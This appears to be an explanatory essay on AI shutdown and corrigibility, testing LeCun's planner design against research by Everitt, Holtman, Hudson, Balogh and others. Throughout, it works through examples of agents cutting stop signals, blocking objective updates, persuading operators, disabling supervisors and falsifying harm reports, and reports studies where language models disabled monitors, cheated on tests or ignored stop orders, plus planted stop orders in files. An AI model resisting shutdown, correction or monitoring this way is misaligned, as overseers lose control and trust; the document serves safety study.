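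Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward on condition that the machine is obedient, that the operator stays vigilant, and that people lose nothing on average by a shutdown. If any policy meets these conditions, the algorithm finds one. But vigilance and harmlessness depend on what people really value, so the designers would have to supply the human's utility function. If they had it, they could program the machine to maximise it and would have little need for stop orders. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or penalties for large or irreversible effects.

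A filter must also leave the planner at least one plan it can use. If every route carries a slight risk that the robot will miss an order, a filter with no tolerance rejects them all. Suppose engineers instead allow a 1% chance that an order comes and the robot keeps running. If the robot leaves the signal alone and faces an order 20% of the time, it can ignore at most one order in twenty. If it reduces the chance of an order to 0.5%, it can ignore every order and still satisfy the constraint. Testing with inserted orders avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how often real orders come.

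A planner would support LeCun's claim if it checked its plans only for obedience to the orders it received, could block orders with little effort, and still did not block them. The arithmetic predicts that such a planner would block them.

### Rules against influencing the order

A rule against influencing the order would also cover persuasion, but it needs a baseline for what would otherwise have happened. If the baseline is the robot staying in its dock, the robot influences the order just by setting out.

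Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to handle this. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. An operator's decision about whether to stop a robot fits the description. Designers choose a default behaviour for the machine and predict how the delicate part would develop under it. The planner then scores each action a as

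U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the course the delicate part would take under the default action ā. Everything else responds to the plan as usual. Changing the delicate part no longer changes the score, so the planner has no reason to do it. *Human Control* treats Taylor's causal indifference as a special case of this method.

The next table applies it to the fetching robot, which obeys any order it receives. Under its default behaviour, the robot receives an order with probability 0.2.

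| First action | Ordinary expected cost | Cost with the chance of an order held at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the signal alone | 2 | 2 |
| Cut the signal | 1 | 3 |
| Talk the operator out of it | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Trigger the order | 11 | 3 |

Every kind of interference now raises the cost by exactly the effort it takes, including kinds the designers never thought of, which no list of tampering penalties can cover.

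The result depends on what the designers count as delicate. The table holds fixed the chance that an order reaches the robot. If the designers instead hold fixed only the operator's decision to send an order, a robot that cuts the wire predicts that the order will never arrive. It can then finish the errand with a penalty of 1, so cutting the wire is again the best plan. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalize the robot for continuing after a person sends an order, even if the order never reaches it.

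Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent that plans as if the person will stay on the path takes the long way, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path. A robot built this way wouldn't break its stop signal, but it would keep working if the signal broke by itself.

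Designers can predict the delicate part by simulating a policy they trust, by writing a rule for how it usually changes, or by assuming it will stay as it is now. The last method works badly for stop orders. Because no order has arrived yet, the robot would plan as if none ever will, and would again choose the ladder that is dangerous to stop on.

With any baseline, the planner can't act on some of what it knows about its operator. Suppose an order to stop counts as a loss of 10. A detour takes 0.5 in effort and has a 0.2 chance of an order, while a short cut through a crowded room takes no effort but has a 0.9 chance. An ordinary planner expects a loss of 2.5 from the detour and 9 from the short cut, so it takes the detour. If the chance is held at 0.2 for both routes, the expected loss from the short cut falls to 2, and the robot takes the short cut, where its operator will almost certainly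 stop it.

Removing the incentive also does not prevent accidental damage. A robot with no incentive to avoid orders could still carry a load so tall that it hides the corridor from the operator. Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if such side effects are unlikely to be bad, and regard proving stability as an open problem. In their simulation of recommender systems, users become more interested in the topics they are shown. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift.

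The method suits LeCun's planner in one respect, because the planner's world model is a simulator. For effects that unfold over several steps, the method needs a quantity that a simulator can compute but experiments alone can't reveal. Nobody can fully check the result, because it concerns what the operator would have done if the robot had behaved differently. A useful test would run the same operators with a robot following the default policy and compare their stop orders with the model's prediction.

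### Short horizons

If a planner counts costs over only the next ten steps, it has no incentive to prevent a shutdown at step 50 until that step comes within its horizon. The short horizon therefore only delays the incentive to disable the off switch. Suppose a robot keeps a freezer cold, and its objective assigns a cost of 1 to each step it spends switched off and a cost of 1 to disabling the switch. There is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off at step 50. At the start, the shutdown lies beyond the horizon, so the robot leaves the switch alone. At step 46, the horizon extends to step 56, so the robot counts six lost steps, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. This is more than the cost of disabling the switch, so the robot disables it.

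The short horizon does rule out slow schemes. Any interference that takes five steps or more would have to begin by step 45, when it isn't yet worth the effort. It also limits this robot's stake to 10, however long the freezer will need the robot. With a horizon of five steps, the expected loss from a shutdown never exceeds 1, so the robot never gains by disabling the switch. Designers can work out such a limit in advance, but not for a planner that counts future losses indefinitely. However, a robot that looks only five steps ahead also won't take useful actions whose benefits come later, such as ordering a part that takes a week to arrive.

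LeCun's critic is meant to overcome this weakness, and it restores the robot's incentive to disable the switch. Suppose the critic estimates the freezer's costs up to step 100. After ten simulated steps, it assigns a further cost of 0.2 × 50 = 10 to states where the switch works and none to states where it doesn't. The robot therefore disables the switch at the start. This requires the critic to have been trained on both kinds of state or to generalise to them.

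Many existing planners of this type measure only how far the last predicted state is from the goal. Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, point out that the cost of reaching a goal is asymmetric, because some changes can't be reversed, and that this limits when distance can stand in for remaining cost. Shutdown can be one of these changes. A robot switched off one step from the storeroom is close to its goal by distance, but it will never get there. A planner that uses distance may therefore underestimate how much shutdown would add to its remaining cost. A better estimate of that cost makes the planner more useful, but also corrects this error.

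A hierarchy of plans has a similar effect. In LeCun's example of a trip to Paris, the level that controls each footstep may plan only a second ahead, but it serves a day-long plan. If the top level predicts that a shutdown at noon would ruin the trip, it can give the lower levels the subgoal of getting out of reach before then. The incentive therefore depends on the longest horizon in the hierarchy, provided that the top level's simplified model includes shutdown. Engineers could test both effects by adding a critic or a higher level to the same planner and checking whether it starts to interfere earlier.

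### Tasks that end

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argues that the robot has no reason to stay on after bringing the coffee. This holds for any task that really finishes. The next errand gives the robot a reason to stay on only if the cost function includes it. A critic trained across many errands might include it, since it learns from costs that arise after the current one ends.

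Keeping a freezer cold is a job with no end, so the robot has an incentive to stay on for as long as it is responsible for the freezer. Many of the jobs that people would give a capable planner are like this, such as running a power grid or guarding a network. Designers can divide such a job into shifts and score each one separately. The incentive to stay on then falls to zero at the end of each shift, but the robot also loses its incentive to do maintenance whose benefits come in the next shift.

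Other tasks finish, but the robot can always make more certain that it has succeeded. Suppose the fetching robot thinks there is a 2% chance that it delivered the wrong item, and it could fix the mistake if it stayed on. Its remaining stake is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. With a 0.2 chance of an order, cutting the signal would gain it only 0.04, much less than the effort of 1, so LeCun's point holds here in practice. But if delivering the wrong item would mean a loss of 10,000, a doubt of only 0.1% leaves a stake of 10, and the robot cuts the signal after delivery.

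Designers could declare the errand permanently complete when the robot is 99% confident that it is done. This removes the robot's reason to stay on, but the robot will no longer correct the errand in cases where it was wrong. To check whether LeCun's point holds in practice, designers could give a planner an easy way to disable its off switch just after it finishes, and vary both its doubt that it succeeded and the penalty for failure.

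### Ignorance of the switch

If the world model doesn't represent the stop signal, the robot predicts that it will finish the errand at a cost of 0 and that cutting the wire, which appears useless, would add 1. It therefore leaves the wire alone. Because it expects no stop order, it has the same faults as the indifferent robot, which acts as if no order will come. For example, both choose the ladder and neglect a broken receiver.

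The two differ when the world model improves. An indifferent robot can know all about the switch and still have no reason to disable it, because its score compensates for every order. An ignorant robot leaves the switch alone only until it learns that orders exist and expects them often enough. For an errand worth 10, it cuts the signal once it puts the chance of an order above 0.1, and two stops in its first fifteen errands would be enough for that. Using the switch therefore teaches the robot to disable it, so a long trial in which nobody needs to stop the robot is weak evidence of how it will behave after someone does.

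Deleting interrupted runs from the training data might not stop a model from learning about its off switch, since it could still learn from a manual or from watching another robot stop. The model also needs to predict what people do, which includes an operator reaching for the button. Developers who select models for performance will tend to select against ignorance of the switch. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that an agent whose decisions a human can override will generally do worse if it ignores how the override works.

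Designers can create this ignorance deliberately. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a machine that learns about the real world and then builds a second, intentionally inaccurate world model. The machine works out the best action in the second world and performs it in the real one. Holtman uses this design to build an emergency stop button, among other safety mechanisms. If the second model leaves out stop orders, learning about the switch doesn't lead the machine to interfere with it, because the search never uses that knowledge. For the same reason, the machine still can't prepare for being stopped.

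Engineers can test for ordinary ignorance by showing the world model a pressed button and seeing whether its predictions change, but the result holds only until the model's next update. To test for deliberate ignorance, they need to check whether the robot's plans stay the same after it has learned everything about the button.

### Learning from interruptions

Stop orders can also change how a machine values its options. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and brings it in to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to prefer sorting, although its designers consider carrying more important.

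Orseau and Armstrong want such a machine to learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It doesn't matter whether the machine got to take that action. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that the machine actually took, which may be one that a person forced on it. Sarsa therefore assigns low values to places where people tend to interrupt the machine, and learns to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong repair it by having it use the action that its own policy would have chosen.

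*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributed the difference to whether a method learns about the policy it is following or another one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't explain it, since the repaired Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores overrides. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the usual Sarsa ignores an override's effect on the current action but accounts for its effect on later ones, and so tries to disable the off switch. Methods that use only total reward, such as evolution strategies, have an even broader incentive to avoid overrides. They may also favour policies that look harmless when an overseer inspects them.

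LeCun's intrinsic cost is fixed, so it avoids the warehouse robot's bias. However often people bring the robot in from the rain, the cost function still values carrying above sorting. But if the robot's world model predicts that it will be shut down outdoors half the time, its planner will still choose sorting to avoid the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a policy that is optimal given the interruptions is not, in general, safely interruptible.

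Engineers could reduce the incentive to avoid being stopped by choosing which commands the world model learns from. Suppose a stop order works by briefly replacing the command that goes to the motors. If the world model learns from the commands that the motors received, it learns what each action does when the robot carries it out. A search that assumes the robot will carry out its plan then ignores interruptions, much as Q-learning does. If the model instead learns from the commands that the planner issued, it predicts that they will often fail near the operator, which gives the robot a reason to keep away from her. Langlois and Everitt warn that a machine that ignores overrides also fails to notice and avoid damage to itself. For example, a robot trained on the commands its motors received would keep planning as if a worn motor still worked.

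The trainable critic is more exposed to the effects of interruption than the intrinsic cost. It learns from the costs that followed each stored state, including those that followed a stop order, so it resembles standard Sarsa. If operators stop the robot on 20% of its trips down one corridor, at a cost of 10 each time, the critic will learn to assign that corridor a cost of about 2. The robot will then take a detour that costs 1, even if its search never simulates a stop order. Engineers could train the critic on simulated continuations without interruptions. Deleting the interrupted runs is a poorer remedy, because Orseau and Armstrong expect it to introduce its own bias.

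LeCun said in 2019 that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that their handlers could teach them to behave. If handlers teach a robot by stopping it, they want it to learn to avoid whatever made them stop it, but it may also learn from the same data to avoid the handlers. Handlers could test this directly by interrupting two robots equally often, one with each kind of critic, and checking whether either then takes longer routes to avoid them.

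The proofs for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume a finite environment in which the machine can always get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action in every state. To allow this exploration, the chance that a stop signal takes effect must start below one and only approach it over time, whereas an operator would want the first signal to work.

### Weak search and switches out of reach

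A planner can have a reason to disable its shutdown switch but fail to find out how. Suppose doing so takes an exact sequence of five actions, with ten choices at each step, so that one random sequence in 100,000 succeeds. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has about a 1% chance of finding it. But the planner searches again after every step. If the same sequence would work from any state, the chance of finding it at least once in 100 searches is about 63%.

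Better search methods concentrate on sequences close to the best ones found so far. They find routes easily, because each step towards the storeroom lowers the predicted cost. They may take longer to find the sequence that disables the switch, because four of its five actions bring no benefit. The same weakness would keep the robot from finding a key and using it to open a locked storeroom. Researchers could give a planner harmless puzzles that take as many steps as disabling its switch, and compare how quickly more computing power helps it do each task. If it starts to solve the puzzles and disable the switch at about the same level of computing power, weak search protects people only from planners that aren't very useful.

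People can also put the switch where the planner can't reach it. This raises e, the effort of interfering, which has to exceed p × S for every route the planner might find. LeCun argued in 2019 that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to attack. He noted that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This is a good reason to expect that people could destroy a robot in a warehouse, but a weaker reason to expect that they would decide to in time, because the robot can still try to persuade whoever holds the switch.

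The idea of a switch outside the planner's control also assumes a clear boundary between the machine and its surroundings. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a boundary is unrealistic for robots, which are part of the world they act on. The switch, its cable and the operator are in that world too. Carey and Everitt add that pulling the plug may be dangerous if the machine runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has passed its work to other machines.

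Engineers can measure e only for the routes they know about, so a switch that passes their tests may still be unsafe. They can make a pass more convincing by giving a team of attackers more time, tools and access than the planner will have.

If a shutdown is set by a timer that nobody can alter, the robot has nobody to persuade. When the power goes off at 2:00 every morning whatever the robot does, it gains nothing by interfering. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem, because a machine that learns to ignore interruptions won't prepare for them. An ordinary planner can predict the power cut and set its crate down at 1:55. But the timer can't replace the operator's switch, because it won't stop the robot when a child runs into the corridor at noon.

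## Whether the objective itself can be corrected

A timer or an off switch can stop a planner but cannot repair a bad cost function. To correct the objective, operators have to replace that function and let the planner keep running. The corrected planner keeps all its abilities and uses them for a different goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) points out that a shutdown can be treated as a change of goal, and a change of goal can be treated as a shutdown after which a different agent takes over. The takeover can be worse than the shutdown under the old cost function, because the new agent may undo work that the old function favoured.

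### A new cost at step 5

A robot has ten steps to move ten boxes from a hall into a storeroom, one box per step. Its cost function adds 1 for each box left in the hall at the end. The operators have found that the storeroom is damp, so after step 5 they will replace this function with one that adds 1 for each box in the storeroom. The robot will then spend steps 6 to 10 carrying five boxes back out. Blocking the update takes an effort of 1 and no time.

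| First action | Planner that predicts it will follow the new cost | Planner that assumes it will finish its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the update alone | 10 | 0 |
| Block the update | 1 | 1 |

The first planner predicts ten boxes in the hall and scores that outcome with the old function, the only one it has. Its stake in preventing the update is 10, so it blocks the update. A shutdown after step 5 would have lowered its score by only 5, because five boxes would have stayed in the storeroom.

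If this planner can't reach the update channel, it can work against its later self. Locking the storeroom after the fifth box and destroying the key takes an effort of 1 and lowers the expected cost from 10 to 6. If the operators still had to learn about the damp from the robot's camera, the planner could also point the camera elsewhere.

The stake depends on how far the two functions disagree. If the update only set a speed limit that lost the robot one box, the stake would be 1, and blocking would gain nothing. A planner that accepts many small adjustments may therefore still resist correction of a serious mistake.

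The second planner predicts that no boxes will be left in the hall, so by its calculation, blocking the update could only add 1 to its penalty. All ten boxes will actually end up there, but because of this mistake the planner doesn't block the update, and the operators stay in control. The mistake also wastes ten trips. Neither planner takes the sensible course of leaving the boxes where they are.

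### What a planner predicts about itself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction for agents that can rewrite themselves. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current utility function and predicts that its later self will follow whatever function is then installed. An "ignorant" agent also judges the future by its current function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions.

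A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic version makes the change, and then only needs to make sure that nobody reverses it. The realistic version, which scores the future by its current utility function, doesn't make the change, because its later self would stop trying to win.

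A realistic agent that starts out optimal will provably change itself only into versions that are also optimal by its original objective function. *Model-based Utility Functions*, cited here in its 2011 version, had earlier reached a weaker result for agents that change themselves only for a strict gain.

The proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also covers how steeply an agent discounts later rewards. This is good news if the original utility function is right, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change a wrong one.

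Their model covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, add a user who can also change the reward function. In this paper, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent receives the correct function if it passes the user. The realistic kind of agent walks around the user and collects rocks. The ignorant kind neither avoids the user nor tampers with the function, so it receives the correct function and collects diamonds.

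This result assumes that the function scores only the state of the world and that changing the function affects the world only through what the agent does. The second assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the function, because the agent could then gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

In its simplest form, LeCun's planner is ignorant, meaning that it doesn't account for future updates to its cost. In LeCun's April 2022 slides, the search chooses every action up to the horizon under the current cost. The world model predicts what each action would do, and updating the cost doesn't change those effects. An update changes which actions the robot will choose later, but the search plans those actions as if the cost will stay the same. Replanning doesn't help, because at step 3 the planner again plans every action up to step 10 in this way. A shutdown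 is different because it stops the motors from responding, and a good world model predicts that.

So the way operators install a correction matters. If they stop the robot, change the function and restart it, even the simple planner can foresee the interruption and has a stake of at least 5 in it. If the planner's world model also predicts that the restarted robot will empty the storeroom, the stake is 10.

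Two of LeCun's additions could make the planner more realistic. The first is a hierarchy whose top level chooses subgoals, such as filling the storeroom by evening, and has to predict how the lower levels will respond. If its training data include days when operators changed the cost function, it may predict that the boxes will end up back in the hall. The second is the trainable critic, which could also learn from periods after an update. If engineers train it on costs from the new function, it becomes partly hedonistic and favours states that lead to lenient functions. If they rescore those periods with the old function, it learns that updates lead to high costs.

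### Immutable to whom

An ignorant planner can damage its own guardrails by accident, which helps to explain why LeCun wants them to be immutable. If its shortest route runs under a leaking pipe that might corrupt the memory holding a guardrail, its search counts any damage to the motors but not the loss of the guardrail. Locking the cost function against the planner's own learning and actions protects against such accidents, and can still leave operators able to change it.

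LeCun's writings don't distinguish between an objective that the machine can't change and one that its operators can't change either. Meta AI's account of his design explains "immutable" as "not trainable", which restricts only the machine's learning. The 2022 paper's ban on external modification, read literally, also rules out repairs by the operators. Yet in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to provide a way to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.

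A guardrail might keep a robot away from people but fail to recognise anyone in a wheelchair. If the operators cannot change the guardrail, they can only scrap the robot or add a separate term for wheelchairs. Adding a term would satisfy both of LeCun's requirements, since the old guardrail stays as it was, but it works only for omissions. If a guardrail wrongly forbids the robot from approaching someone who has collapsed, and the planner discards every plan that breaks a guardrail, no additional term can permit the rescue. If the planner adds up costs instead, a large enough reward can cancel the guardrail, so making the guardrail immutable does not guarantee that the robot will obey it.

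If the guardrail is immutable only to the planner, operators can fix either mistake. But the update channel and the people who use it are then part of the world that the planner acts on, and a realistic planner has a reason to influence what they do. An intruder could also use the channel to remove the guardrail. Everitt and colleagues see a trade-off, because a realistic agent protects its utility function from accidents while an ignorant one lets the user change it.

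LeCun's Facebook example from the 2019 debate was a real case of a mistaken objective. The company had given up click-throughs and, about two years before the debate, had also dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". He said Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that it had put this objective into a system that was not very smart but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours a day. He added that the system was presumably still optimising a fixed objective, inside a company that maximised profit, so the public couldn't switch it off.

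LeCun found the story unremarkable because laws and contracts also need revision when they have bad effects. He thought both sides could agree on the need for updates, but that they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose bad objective nobody could modify.

Russell's argument about design is stronger, since a company with many capable engineers deployed at least two objectives that it later abandoned. LeCun is right that people replaced those objectives. But he also wrote in the same thread that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, so we can't tell from this case whether a planner that foresaw its own correction would allow it.

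### Repairs for a change of objective

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, proposes combining a fixed objective with a replaceable one. The agent has a permanent "container" function, which looks up a "payload" function that authorised people can replace through an input terminal. In LeCun's terms, the container would be immutable, but those people could still correct the payload.

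A plain container makes the agent hedonistic, because the agent can improve its score by getting people to upload a more generous payload. Holtman therefore extends his 2019 correction to changes of objective. When the payload changes, the container adds a balancing term of

J_old − J_new,

where J_old is the cost that an agent with the old payload would expect from that point on, and J_new is the same for the new payload. Suppose two of the five boxes in the storeroom are already too sodden to lift, so that the new function will charge the robot 2 whatever it does. Without the balancing term, it expects a cost of 2 from the update and 1 from blocking it, so it blocks. With the term, the update costs 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and the robot leaves it alone.

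The balancing term doesn't always remove the incentive. In a later version of Holtman's car factory, people attack the petrol line if it keeps running after the update, because they assume something is broken. The real agent would obey the update, so this attack would never happen. But J_old describes an imaginary agent that ignores the update, and the predicted attack makes that agent's future worse. The balancing term then undercompensates the real agent, which lobbies to delay the update when its lobbying power is in a middle range. At higher power, the real agent stops lobbying, because the imaginary agent could hold off the attack by lobbying. Holtman finds this encouraging, but the result comes from one toy world with one kind of manipulation.

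He compares the agent to a government office that keeps approving subsidies until the policy changes, even though its staff know the subsidies have failed. He also states, without proof, that engineers can get the same behaviour from his learning agent by having it predict that the terminal's setting will never change. This design is close to that of the second planner in the step-5 example. In 2021 Holtman applied his method of planning in a deliberately inaccurate world model to an agent with such a terminal.

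Holtman widens his earlier penalty to cover a large set of possible future goals, so that the agent doesn't neglect equipment it would need only for its next goal. The designers have to think of those goals in advance, although they can revise the list through the terminal.

Hudson takes another route, which starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse updates. Refusing is then always cheaper than spending effort to prevent them. The next step is to score every action as if the agent were going to refuse, and to add a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximises only this score for its current action, so it gains nothing by protecting its later score. With a bonus of 0.1, the box-moving robot's options look like this:

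| Action | Old cost | Transformed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the channel open and accept the update | 10 | −0.1 |
| Leave the channel open and refuse the update | 0 | 0 |
| Block the channel, but accept any update | 1 | 0.9 |

The robot leaves the channel open and accepts the update. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that places no value on the agent's goals, and that it doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives. An extension penalises the agent for building helpers that would resist correction, but designers must list the actions that create such helpers.

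In one of Hudson's simulations, an agent picks fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, an update makes it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour. Agents with a large reward for being updated did almost as well, but they often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervisor.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models were told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt also gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still cheated about 92% of the time. This shows that the models can follow a description of the goal, but it is weaker evidence about how a planner that searches for the lowest cost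 would behave.

The method's weak point is its assumption that refusal adds no cost. If the operators would respond to a refusal by unplugging the robot after step 5, the first two options would each cost 5 more. Blocking would then have the lowest cost, as long as the operators didn't notice it. The attack on Holtman's factory raises the same difficulty, because both methods depend on what people would do to a machine that ignored them.

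### Influencing the people who write the correction

A correction gives the planner more to influence than a stop order does, because it also specifies what to change. *Human Control* notes that even an agent that meets the paper's strict standard for shutdown could manipulate people's other instructions. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Penalties for manipulation are a poor defence because, as Holtman points out, nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects it.

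Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to make the outcome of a correction independent of the agent's influence. In the first, the agent treats corrections as evidence of a goal it can't change, much like the uncertain robot in the off-switch game. It can plan for a correction before it arrives, so the box-moving robot might leave the boxes in the hall from the start. But it has a reason to seek more information, possibly by interrogating people, and it may dismiss a valid correction if its model of them is wrong.

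In the second approach, the agent follows the function that people would have given it if it had acted on a fixed, safe policy, such as waiting beside the operators. The robot then can't change the function it follows through anything it says or hides. But it may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made in the imagined case. Suppose the operators discovered the damp only because the robot brought out a mouldy box. They wouldn't have discovered it if the robot had waited beside them, so the robot would ignore their correction and go on filling the storeroom.

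### What would settle the question

In 2023, *Human Control* reported that no algorithm had yet given a system reason to accept corrections in every plausible toy example. Hudson's method is a candidate for such an algorithm, and researchers could test it in Holtman's factory example, where people react to a machine that ignores them.

Engineers could test LeCun's design by running the step-5 example and giving the planner an easy way to block the update. They could compare a simple planner with one that has a higher planning level, one whose critic has learned from past updates, and one that expects a restart. If only the simple planner doesn't block the update, its acceptance depends on a limitation that LeCun's improvements would remove. If none of the four blocks it, even when the new cost reverses the old one, his confidence that people can repair objectives will be much better supported.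 He could settle the remaining ambiguity by specifying who may change a guardrail and whether they can do it while the machine is running.

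## What tests of shutdown behaviour have shown

Of the systems researchers have tested, small simulated agents are most like the fetching robot. They have an explicit reward that doesn't change, and their worlds are simple enough for researchers to calculate the best action. The off-switch task in the 2017 *AI Safety Gridworlds* is an early example. An agent had to cross a room to its goal, passing a square where an interruption could end its run. It could first take a detour to press a button that turned the interruption off. Some learning methods produced agents that pressed the button, and others didn't. This showed that the incentive to disable an off switch can appear in practice, but it didn't show how large a reward would remove that incentive.

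### An agent that can disable its supervisor

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, calculates such a reward. An agent earns r for each step it spends on its own task. People sometimes ask it for water, with a 0.5 chance of a new request at each step, and it earns R for serving a request within two steps. A supervisor checks every action the agent proposes. If the action would leave someone thirsty, the supervisor serves the water instead and ends the agent's run, so the agent earns nothing more. (Balogh calls the two networks mother and child, after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of giving AI "maternal instincts".)

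Balogh then gives the agent an action that disables the supervisor. It takes one step, after which the agent can work on its own task forever. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%, so if r is 1, disabling the supervisor is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19. The temptation is greatest when a request has one step left. If the agent serves that request and keeps the supervisor, it can expect about 14.5 + 5.45R. The two options are equal when R is 0.8165. In general, the threshold is

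R*/r = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp),

where γ is the discount factor (0.95) and p is the chance of a request (0.5).

The ratio is the reward for serving one person divided by the reward for one step of the agent's own work. If its own work earns 10 per step, the agent disables the supervisor unless serving someone earns at least 8.165. The threshold is higher for more patient agents. If rewards lose only 1% of their value per step, the formula gives 0.96, so serving someone has to earn almost as much as a step of the agent's own work.

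In the simulation, an agent earned a reward of 3 for serving a request and 6 for a step of its own work. Agents frequently disabled a supervisor that ended the run after a mistake, and this happened in all five runs of each version. When the supervisor instead corrected the mistake and let the agent continue, the chance that the agent disabled it rounded to zero.

Balogh explains that the corrected agents kept the supervisor because it did their work for them, and they never learned to serve water themselves. This result therefore doesn't show that correction makes an agent accept supervision. The stop signal did teach agents to serve people, even when their own work earned more than serving, but it also gave them something to gain by removing the supervisor.

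Balogh also compares penalties with a hard filter like the one in the stricter version of LeCun's design. When serving earns a reward of 3, a penalty of 100 for harm no longer prevents harm once the agent's own task earns more than 103. The filter rejects harmful actions however much the agent would gain from them. But it protects only the people who ask for water, and Balogh acknowledges that it doesn't protect the supervisor.

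Another of Balogh's experiments gives agents a new action that brings high reward and hides harm by falsifying the report of what happened to the person waiting. Agents that had learned what was acceptable from these reports took this action on almost every step. The reported harm was zero, but the real harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. Agents that judged harm by the person's actual state kept it at the unavoidable level, without a separate rule against hiding it.

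This supports penalizing a planner for continuing to run after a person sends an order, even if the planner hasn't registered it. But Balogh's successful agents could observe the person's state correctly, whereas a robot must rely on sensors that it can point away from the person.

Like LeCun's planner, these agents had a fixed objective and a known model of the world. But they learned policies in advance instead of searching for a plan at each step, so they are closer to the fast mode in his design.

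### Language models

Language models differ more from LeCun's planner because they don't calculate the cost of each plan when they act. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish found in 2026 that some of the most advanced models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) cites that work and studies what models do after they receive a stop order.

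Researchers took recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work, inserted a stop order partway through, and recorded the next response. They tested seven models with six kinds of order at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that an order came from the trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. In recorded conversations with real developers, the rate was 1.4%.

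The researchers also ran the two sets of benchmark tasks without the signature check. In a third experiment, they hid an unauthorised stop order in a file or query result that the model would read. The right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Wrongly stopped by a planted order |
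|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance in the middle column may be caution about forged orders. Without a check, Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine orders but stopped for only one planted order. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine order and most of the planted ones. An engineer writing a guardrail for obedience would face the same trade-off, because the cost function has to define what counts as an order.

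Doubt about who sent the order doesn't explain every failure. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature. Biyani and colleagues had another model classify the reasons given for non-compliance. In the developer conversations, about a quarter of the non-compliant responses put the task first. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was that the order looked suspicious (38.6%). On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The stated reasons may not be the real causes.

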